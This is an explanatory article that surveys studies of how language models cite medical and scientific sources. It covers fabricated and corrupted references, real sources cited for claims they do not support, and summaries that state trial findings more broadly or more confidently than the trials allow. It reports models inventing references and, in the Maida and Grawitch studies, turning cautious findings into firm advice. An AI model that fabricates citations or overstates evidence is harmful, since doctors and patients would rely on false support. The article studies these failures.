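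The models gave no identifier (DOI or PMID) for 54% of the fabricated references, compared with 26% of the others. A missing identifier is therefore a weak warning sign, but 36 of the 85 fabricated references had a wrong one. Three more had an identifier that Seifi and Seyfi coded as correct, meaning that it led to a real publication with the cited title and authors. If those three works exist, as they presumably do, the fabrication count is slightly too high.

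Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested ChatGPT-5 under more ordinary conditions in February and March 2026. They turned 70 recommendations from American guidelines on bone and joint conditions into questions. Five medical students each asked it all 70 questions and checked the references it gave. ChatGPT could search the web, but the team did not control or systematically record when it did.

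The students classed 7.1% of the 2,736 references in the 350 answers as fabricated. Their definition also covered real studies that PubMed does not index, so the share of references to nonexistent works may be lower. Only 49.3% of the references matched PubMed in all seven details, and only 28 answers (8%) had a completely correct reference list.

The students counted any difference from the PubMed record as an error, which helps explain why they marked 31% of the titles wrong. Some of those titles were only cut short, while others combined the titles of two similar studies. The mistakes were also concentrated in certain answers. If each reference had the same independent chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of answers with eight references would be free of errors. The mistakes may have clustered because ChatGPT searched the web for only some answers, but this is a guess because there is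 no record of the searches.

### Why the rates differ

The table compares the tests that give a rate for each model. Where a row lists several models, the rates are in the same order.

| Test | Model | Search | Request | What counted as false | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, April 2023 | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | None | Reviews of broad student topics, with at least 5 sources | No work with the same or nearly the same title and authors | 55%; 18% |
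| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, April 2023 | GPT-3.5 | None | Short medical papers, with at least 3 references and their PMIDs | The work does not exist | 47% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, February–March 2026 | ChatGPT-5 | Available, use not recorded | Answers to questions from orthopaedic guidelines, with references | The work does not exist or is not in PubMed | 7% |
| Seifi and Seyfi, March 2026 | GPT-5.3; DeepSeek-V3; Grok-4 | Off | Exactly 10 papers from 2020 or later on a narrow medical topic | No record in PubMed, Crossref or Google Scholar, or through the DOI | 27%; 8%; 50% |
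| Mobini and colleagues, July–September 2026 | GPT-5.5 at low effort; at high effort | None | 20 references relevant to a given paper | "Unresolved": no close enough match in four databases | 12%; 7% |

The effect of model version is clearest when the prompts stay the same, as they did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and again in Queen and Zou's replication. Comparing rates from different tests can mislead. In the table, GPT-5.3 has a higher rate of false references than GPT-4, but GPT-5.3 had to find ten recent papers on a narrow medical topic, while GPT-4 wrote about subjects such as Stonehenge.

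Search should reduce fabrication, and the rate was lower for ChatGPT-5 with search available (7%) than for GPT-5.3 without it (27%). But the two tests also differed in their topics, requests and definitions, and none of the teams in the table ran the same prompts with search on and off, so search may not explain the difference. Search does not eliminate corrupted references, since Rao and Callison-Burch found frequent errors in individual details even when models could search the web.

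Models do much worse on some topics than others within a single test. In Mobini and colleagues' low-effort run, the average share of references verified ranged from 53.3% to 85.6% across research fields. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found one fabricated reference among ten on immunology and nine among twelve on lung medicine. Those two samples are too small to show that lung medicine is harder in general, but they show how much a result can depend on the questions a researcher chooses.

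The wording of the request may also matter. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared prompts with looser and stricter citation requirements. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references automatically against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims.

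This result is tentative because it comes from only 36 documents from four systems, but it is plausible. If a prompt requires ten references and a model can recall only six suitable papers, it has to leave the request unfinished or make up the other four. Seifi and Seyfi's results show that telling a model not to fabricate references does not solve the problem. A prompt that allows a shorter list might work better, though none of these teams tested that directly.

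The reported rate of false references can depend on how a study defines them. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), a study of the references that six models suggest for passages in published papers, reports that between 39.5% and 81.9% of them matched a record in Dimensions, a large bibliographic database. The remaining 18% to 60% were not necessarily fabricated. The same caution applies to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a much larger audit that checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models against three databases and reports hallucination rates spanning a fivefold range from a low of 11.4%.

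### Which figures describe current models

Of these tests, only Queen and Zou's gives results for models that were current in late 2026. The rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now historical. Those for ChatGPT-5, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 are much more recent but already describe older models. For example, Mobini and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol to help with the text and code when they wrote up their GPT-5.5 results in October 2026.

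Such delays are common. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) analyzed 1,845 publications that compare language models. The median tested model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. Of the publications from 2026, 69% tested a model that was at least a year old. Turner cites as an example an April 2026 study that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. He recommends that researchers release their results as preprints, before peer review delays them further.

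Older rates still matter after a better model appears, because some people keep using the older one. In 2023, the free version of ChatGPT ran a model that fabricated references three times as often as the paid version's model. The low rates for GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 come from tests on broad student topics. None of these teams has tested either model on the narrow medical questions that produced so many false references in March 2026.

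## Real sources that do not support the sentence

Retrieval can almost eliminate fabricated references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) sent 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool that retrieves documents before it answers. They examined all 4,979 citations in the answers and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited works supported the answers, which matters more to a doctor about to act on an answer.

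*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. A real study in mice may support a claim about mice but still be a poor basis for choosing a patient's dose. Retrieval also helps with the second question, citation support, but much less reliably.

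### How a real trial ends up behind a false sentence

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot with web search whether velorin, the imaginary drug from the first section, prevents strokes in older people. The only velorin trial, a twelve-week study of adults with type 2 diabetes, measured only blood pressure, which fell by 4 mmHg. Its abstract opens with the remark that high blood pressure causes many strokes. The finding that blood pressure hardly changed in patients over 65 appears only in the full paper. The search also finds a larger study in which a different drug reduced strokes in older people.

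The chatbot can now go wrong in at least five ways, each time with a correct reference to the velorin trial.

| What the model does | What it writes | Why the trial does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the claim from memory, then looks for a source | "Velorin prevents strokes." | The trial did not count strokes. |
| Reads only the abstract | "Velorin lowers blood pressure in older adults with diabetes." | The full paper reports hardly any change in patients over 65. |
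| Takes a background remark for a finding | "A trial of velorin found that high blood pressure causes strokes." | The remark came from earlier research. The trial did not test it. |
| Merges two studies | "Velorin lowered blood pressure and reduced strokes in older people." | The reduction in strokes came from the study of the other drug. |
| Drops a condition | "Velorin lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg." | All the patients had type 2 diabetes, and the trial lasted only twelve weeks. |

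The first error depends on whether a system retrieves documents and writes from them, or writes first and then searches for a document to match each sentence. Search engines rank documents on the same subject as the query highly, so the velorin trial would rank high for a sentence about velorin and strokes even though it did not count strokes. Even if a source found afterwards supports the sentence, it does not show where the model got the claim.

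The software often reads only the abstract because many full papers are behind a paywall or in a PDF it cannot open. Dropping a condition from a finding is a form of overgeneralisation, which can also occur in text without citations.

*Generating Medical Errors* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes two real cases from GPT-4 with retrieval. In one, the model wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, and cited a source that had concluded the opposite. In the other, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send a lower current in both directions. A hurried reader who opened that source could easily have missed the mismatch, because it was a genuine document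 about defibrillators.

### Support for one statement and for a whole answer

Stanford HAI reports two measures of support. Statement-level support is the percentage of statements supported by at least one source in the same answer. Response-level support is the percentage of answers in which every statement is supported.

Statement-level support is lenient in one respect, because a statement passes if any source in the answer backs it, even if the model cited a different one for it. Response-level support fails the whole answer if a single statement is unsupported, however minor, which makes it a strict measure.

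A low error rate per statement can therefore mean a high error rate per answer. If each statement independently has a 5% chance of lacking support, about 64% of 20-statement answers will contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.95²⁰). The table gives this percentage for other error rates and answer lengths.

| Chance that a statement lacks support | 5 statements | 10 statements | 20 statements | 40 statements |
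|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

In practice the errors are not independent, because a model that misreads one paper may write several unsupported statements about it in the same answer. For a given number of errors, this clustering means that fewer answers are affected, but the affected answers contain more errors each.

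### SourceCheckup

The best-known test of citation support in medicine is SourceCheckup, a program that James Zou's group at Stanford presented in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, breaks each answer into statements, and uses a language model to judge whether the sources support each statement.

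The published study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their cited sources, and some sources contradicted the statements. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

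Those two figures suggest that GPT-4o's errors were heavily concentrated in some of its answers. If errors were independent, a 30% error rate would leave half of the answers fully supported only if a typical answer had about two statements. Most answers were probably longer, since seven models answering 800 questions would give 5,600 answers, or about ten pairs of statements and sources per answer.

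The type of question may explain part of the unevenness. An earlier version of the study tested five models on 1,200 questions based on three kinds of text: patient pages from the Mayo Clinic, articles for physicians from UpToDate, and posts from a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to doctors. According to Stanford HAI, the models did worst on the Reddit questions, which often have no clear answer and draw on several areas of medicine. Even for GPT-4 with retrieval, the cited sources fully supported only 30% of the answers to these questions. People without medical training, who are the least able to notice a poor source, are also the most likely to ask such questions.

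The earlier version also shows that a source can exist without supporting the statement it is cited for. Four of the five models often gave web addresses that did not work. GPT-4 with retrieval did not have that problem, but up to 30% of its statements still had no support in its sources. All these models are now several generations old, so the rates are historical.

### HalluHard and the effect of search

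*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a harder test for newer models, with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. A second language model writes two follow-up questions, each based on the previous answer, so every conversation has three answers. For the first three subjects, the prompts include an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

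The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half had more than 1,000 citations and the other half had 5 to 30. For each model, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions and sampled up to five claims from each answer, with a maximum of 1,500 claims. An automated judge then checked whether each claim's reference was correct and whether the cited work supported the content.

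The team ran two of the models on the research questions with and without web search. The last column of the table shows the share of claims with a correct reference to a work that does not support them, calculated as the share that failed either test minus the share with a faulty reference.

| Model | Web search | Faulty reference | Unsupported content | Correct reference but unsupported content |
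|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | On | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

With search on, more than 90% of each model's references were correct. The share of claims with a correct reference that did not support them fell by half for Claude Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 Thinking. More of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims had a correct reference that supported them than with search off, but nearly half of all its claims still cited a real work that did not support them.

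Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they had retrieved, so they could not check the details. Second, Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easy to open and usually state their facts outright, so Claude's lower rate may be due partly to easier sources and partly to better reading. A journal would not accept many of those encyclopedic sources as evidence.

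Results on the medical guidelines were similar. Search cut the share of claims that failed either test from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures probably overstate current error rates on everyday questions, because better models have since been released and Fan and colleagues designed the benchmark to be difficult.

In the three subjects with citations, the error rate rose from one answer to the next within a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones. The model's input for each new answer includes the whole conversation so far, along with its own mistakes, and Fan and colleagues argue that it builds on them.

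In one example, a model wrote that the questions in the SimpleQA test cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper with the right details. But under that paper's criteria, the answers must not change over time. The sentence would have seemed plausible to anyone who knew SimpleQA only as a set of hard questions on many topics.

### Right answers with the wrong passage

A model can also misattribute a claim even when it has the document. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models questions about PDFs averaging 40.6 pages and asked them to mark the exact paragraph, table or figure behind each answer. The test has 1,897 questions on 711 documents from seven fields. An answer earns credit on the main score only when both the answer and the marked passage are correct.

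When both the answer and the supporting passage had to be right, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 76.0 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on answers alone, 87.1 against Gemini's 86.1, but fell to 59.0 when the passage also had to be right. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 85.9 to 17.5. A low score may partly reflect difficulty drawing a box around the right part of a page rather than misunderstanding the source, but many models did not find the right page. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that the Gemini 3 models found it in more than 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B, the strongest open model, in just under 58%. Models did best on academic papers, which have a regular layout.

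Ma and colleagues suggest that a model may answer from background knowledge and then cite a passage that looks relevant, much as in the first row of the velorin table. They removed questions that one Qwen model could answer without the documents, but another model might still be able to answer some of the remaining questions without them.

In 2026, a claim circulated that Stanford researchers had found leading models citing the wrong source about 30% of the time. The claim traces back to The Decoder's article on CiteVQA, which mentions no Stanford group. Ma and colleagues work at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Stanford study with a 30% figure is SourceCheckup, which measured something else in much older models, so the claim may have merged the two studies.

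### Later models and research tools

Some of the newer tests measure something close to support but not support itself. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on. The reviews contained 8,050 references, and the team found problems in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of these problems, 0.6% were fabrications and 77% were what the team calls misattributions.

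According to Yesil Science's description of the study, a misattribution was a valid PMID that led to a different article. Yesil Science presents these as real papers cited for claims they do not contain, but they are corrupted references. The intended paper might support the sentence, though a reader who followed the PMID would find a paper about something else.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines whether models can back clinical claims with exact quotations. On its strictest count of which quotation belongs to which claim, 97.9% of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims had a citation whose quotation passed a word-for-word check, compared with 98.3% for GPT-5.4 and 34.4% for the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Exact quotations make claims easier to check because the reader can see the passage, but they can still fail to support the claim. For example, a model could write "Velorin prevents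 strokes" and quote, word for word, the opening remark of a trial of the drug that high blood pressure causes many strokes.

Quotations also need checking. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's NotebookLM on a literature with a known set of 102 relevant articles. Every article the tools named in the scored searches and finished reviews existed, but NotebookLM altered seven quotations and attributed some material to the wrong source. An altered quotation is a particularly bad error because readers assume that quoted words are the source's own.

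In the same test, Claude cited 79 articles and covered all 18 that the study considered substantial, while Codex cited 27 and covered 13 of the 18. One of the two reviewers ranked Claude first but said its length gave it "more opportunities to get it wrong". The other reviewer preferred Codex.

"Deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, are probably especially prone to this problem, but there is little evidence on them. The company IntuitionLabs summarises an audit in which more than 94% of the links from leading systems worked and more than 80% of the sources were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the systems' statements about their sources were accurate. These figures are second-hand, though they show the same pattern as HalluHard's.

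### How far to trust an automated judge

Nearly all these rates depend on a language model's judgments, because people take so long to read the sources. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check just over 120 claims for HalluHard. An unreliable judge could make the tested model look much better or worse than it is.

Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and sources to test GPT-4, the judge in SourceCheckup. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is reassuring, but the comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because a consensus evens out individual doctors' mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single doctor. GPT-4 was also judging answers from another version of GPT-4, and a model may overlook mistakes it tends to make itself.

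Fan and colleagues compared three automated judges with the verdicts their two postgraduates agreed on. The last three rows of the table show each judge's agreement with those verdicts.

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does the source support the content? |
|---|---|---|
| One postgraduate with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
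| SAFE, an earlier automated checker | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges were more accurate at checking references than at checking content. SAFE, the weakest on content, uses only search-engine snippets, while HalluHard's judge can open web pages and PDFs. On content, the verdicts of HalluHard's judge differed from the postgraduates' on about 15 claims, while the postgraduates differed from each other on about 9. With so few claims, from only ten answers, the gap could be partly chance.

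If the judge was wrong about 12% of the claims, and always in the same direction, the true rate of unsupported content for Claude Opus 4.5 with search could be from about 17% to 42%. The main finding holds even at the lower figure, which is well above the 7.0% rate for faulty references. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate would still be at least about 40%.

HalluHard's judge may mark a supported claim as unsupported, because it receives a selection of at most about 1,500 words from the retrieved sources, which may leave out the supporting sentence. A judge can also accept a citation for a true claim that the cited source does not contain, because the fact may have been in the judge's training data.

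Some errors of support are also harder to catch than others. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tests newer models as judges, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by giving them a citing sentence and the evidence it cites. Its error categories include a changed number, a reversed meaning and an odd phrase in place of a standard scientific term. A judge can spot a changed number by comparing two figures. But to object to "Velorin lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg", it has to recognise that the missing words about diabetes matter, and two competent people might disagree about whether they do.

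### How often human authors miscite

Human authors also cite papers for claims the papers do not support, and the rates for AI-generated text mean little without the human rate for comparison. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes researchers who say that systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles.

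The 25% figure for human references does not separate wrong details, such as a mistaken page number, from unsupported claims. If it includes both, the share that fail to support their sentence is lower, possibly much lower. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 29.5% with search is not directly comparable to the human figure, though the two look close. HalluHard's rates are based on claims, not references, and its questions are deliberately about obscure papers, while researchers writing a journal article choose their own subject and usually know its literature. A fair comparison would give human writers and current models the same questions and have the same people, unaware of who wrote what, check both sets of citations against the full papers.

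## Findings stated more broadly than the study allows

A summary can mislead even if all its sources are real and none of its statements is false. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial that tested dulaglutide, a type 2 diabetes drug, in young people. The table starts with a close paraphrase of the trial's conclusion and broadens it one step at a time.

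| Change | Sentence | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 26 weeks, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week improved blood sugar control more than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on BMI. | Nothing important |
| Drop the details | Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes. | The doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on BMI |
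| Change past tense to present | Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control more than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes. | The sign that this describes what happened in one trial |
| Turn it into a generic | Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control. | Who took the drug, and the comparison with placebo |
| Turn it into advice | Doctors should prescribe dulaglutide to improve blood sugar control. | The fact that the trial's conclusion recommended nothing |

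Most of these sentences may well be true, but the trial alone supports only the first two. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B made several of the changes at once when it called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes, although the trial's conclusion did not mention safety.

Checking whether the cited sources support a claim can miss this kind of overstatement. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) points out that a claim can smooth over something important in its sources even when every one of them supports it. The paper mentions earlier work in which summaries of medical evidence left out the disease subtype that a result applied to.

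### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, six of which they tested in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

Two researchers coded each text's conclusions as "generalised" if they contained a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. Generics such as "children like sweets" are a problem because they don't specify whether they mean some, most or all children. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed with the first two.

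Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many more than 20 of each model's 100 summaries had one. ChatGPT-4o's figure of 45, for example, means that 65 of its summaries had one. The last column gives the result when the model was instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Step-by-step request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
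| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result was almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which just reached statistical significance, so the difference between Claude and the other models is less clear than this suggests.

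The problem appeared almost entirely in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion. When the four older models were simply asked to summarise them, between 83 and 91 of each model's summaries had one. The newer models summarised only medical texts. Medical journals tend to report results in the past tense and state their limits, and most of the models made that wording more general.

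### The comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

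The odds of something are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If 20 of 100 human summaries contain a generalised conclusion, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.85 raises the odds to about 1.21, which means 55 summaries in 100. The range for the confidence interval would be 43 to 66.

Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely than human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and others have repeated the phrase. But the figure is an odds ratio, which is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare, and generalised conclusions are common. If 20% of human-written summaries contained them, for example, an odds ratio of nearly five would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate.

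The combined figure also covers models that differ widely. The published coefficients give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models. The human writers were experts writing for other experts, and a university press office might exaggerate more.

### Tests of later models

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. This was true of most of the models they tested in early 2025, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The trend may not have continued. When Queen and Zou retested published claims about language models, they found that most had weakened or expired within 15 months, and Peters and Chin-Yee's claim dates from April 2025.

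There is little evidence on later models, and none of it repeats the original study at scale. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did not reliably overgeneralise. He calls the check anecdotal, and it covered only one article.

A more careful test found a related fault in GPT-5.2. Panels that write medical guidelines grade each recommendation as strong or weak, and grade the quality of the evidence separately. A weak recommendation leaves room for the doctor's judgement and the patient's preferences. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) tested the model in December 2025 on 59 short clinical cases, each based on a statement from European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy. Three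 specialists judged whether the answers agreed with the guidelines and whether their wording was suitably cautious.

| Guideline statements | Right content | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| 44 strong recommendations | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| 15 weak recommendations | 93.3% | 33.3% |

The model gave the right advice about equally often for strong and weak recommendations, but it worded ten of the 15 weak ones unsuitably. It typically wrote that a doctor "should" or "must" do something that the panel had only cautiously suggested. The number of weak recommendations is small and the model answered each question only once, but the difference in how often it worded strong and weak recommendations unsuitably is too large to be due to chance.

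Two other studies suggest a similar pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did well on questions where a systematic review supported a positive answer, but poorly where the right answer was that there was no evidence. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries that three models wrote for different audiences. Unsupported claims were the most serious problem, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Summaries for patients scored slightly worse than the others.

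### How people and models read generics

Whether a generic misleads depends partly on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Some people saw "statins reduce the risk" of heart problems, while others saw the same claim in the past tense or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied and how credible it was on five-point scales. The team also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

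The table shows how ratings of the generic versions differed from those of laypeople, in points.

| Group | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

When biomedical researchers make a generic claim, they probably mean something narrower than lay readers will understand, and the models' ratings were broader still. Nearly all the laypeople in the study had a bachelor's degree, so it provides little evidence about readers with less education.

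Past-tense wording made findings seem less widely applicable and slightly more credible. But laypeople still read past-tense findings much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. So even if a summary keeps the researchers' past tense, the public may read its findings more broadly than researchers do.

The team also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Among people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 responses, one of which gave the reason that hedging could "dilute the message" for non-expert readers. DeepSeek chose the generic only twice.

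### Spin that passes into the summary

In the dulaglutide example, the model broadened the trial's careful conclusion, but often the published abstract is already misleading. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of randomised trials whose main results were not statistically significant. About 60% of the trials' abstracts contained spin in favour of the treatment.

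Yun and colleagues tested 22 models on 30 such abstracts from cancer trials. Researchers in an earlier project had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin. One trial compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The median time before the disease progressed was 5.4 months with the first and 3.4 months with the second, but the overall difference could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.43). The original abstract concluded that the first treatment was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it, while the rewritten abstract concluded that it was not more effective.

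The models read each version separately and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the version with spin scored 3.38 points higher. When clinicians and cancer researchers answered the same question in the earlier project, the difference was 0.71 points. Removing spin sometimes meant adding results that the original abstract had left out, so some difference in the ratings was reasonable, but the human experts saw the same pairs and were much less affected.

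Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but even the models best at detecting spin gave noticeably higher ratings to the versions with it.

The spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for a ten-year-old. Three models then rated these summaries, and those based on abstracts with spin scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher for benefit, depending on which model did the rating. No lay readers took part, so the experiment does not show how far patients would be misled. It also does not show whether simplifying an abstract adds spin or only preserves it. All 22 models are now old, and the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

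### Possible causes

Models may learn to overgeneralise from human writing. There is good evidence that scientists overgeneralise, including earlier studies that found generics in papers based on small, unrepresentative samples. But nobody has shown that this causes the problem in models. Simple copying can't explain it, because the models broadened medical conclusions that were restricted in the text they were given.

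Another possible explanation is that post-training rewards confident prose. People who rate a model's answers may prefer a clear, widely applicable statement to a precise one with many conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee cite experiments in which training on human ratings made models more helpful but also overconfident. That supports part of the explanation, but no experiment has yet linked this training to broader summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that models may forget earlier skills as they learn new ones, but they offer no direct evidence that this happened here.

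A third explanation is that models may broaden findings because they treat broad claims as more credible, as their ratings of generics suggest, but DeepSeek's results make this less convincing. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as very widely applicable but hardly ever chose them as the best wording, while the DeepSeek chatbot tested in early 2025 often used them in its summaries. As with spin, a model's answer to a direct question doesn't reliably predict how it will write.

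The need to be brief is not a sufficient explanation, since the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to shorten the articles.

### Prompts and settings

In the early 2025 study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and generalised less often when given this instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation.

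The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when a model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, was set to 0 rather than 0.7. Most chatbots do not let users change this setting, so the remedy is mainly for people who use a model through its programming interface. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* also reports the researchers' advice to ask for summaries in the past tense, an approach the study had not tested.

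More specific instructions have worked better. When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling them the correct answer reduced it only to 1.94, so making the models work out the answer themselves seems to have helped. The improvement was smaller on 150 abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin.

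Maida and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly. The share of answers with suitable wording rose from 74.6% to 94.9%. Some improvement was likely because the specialists scored exactly what the prompt asked for, but a doctor could use the same prompt.

Such instructions can also make models too cautious. *CalBrief* (2026) tested whether models could state the strength and scope of evidence in 96 takeaways from sets of papers on AI. When given an explicit policy for judging the strength of evidence, the models consistently understated it.

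### What a summary may leave out

Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee chose too strict a standard. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious prose that scientists write. He says that readers expect a summary to help them make sense of a finding, and that scientists themselves generalise much more freely in the discussion sections of their papers. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified. They did not assess whether the broader claims were true, so Utrecht University's announcement that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases goes further than the study did.

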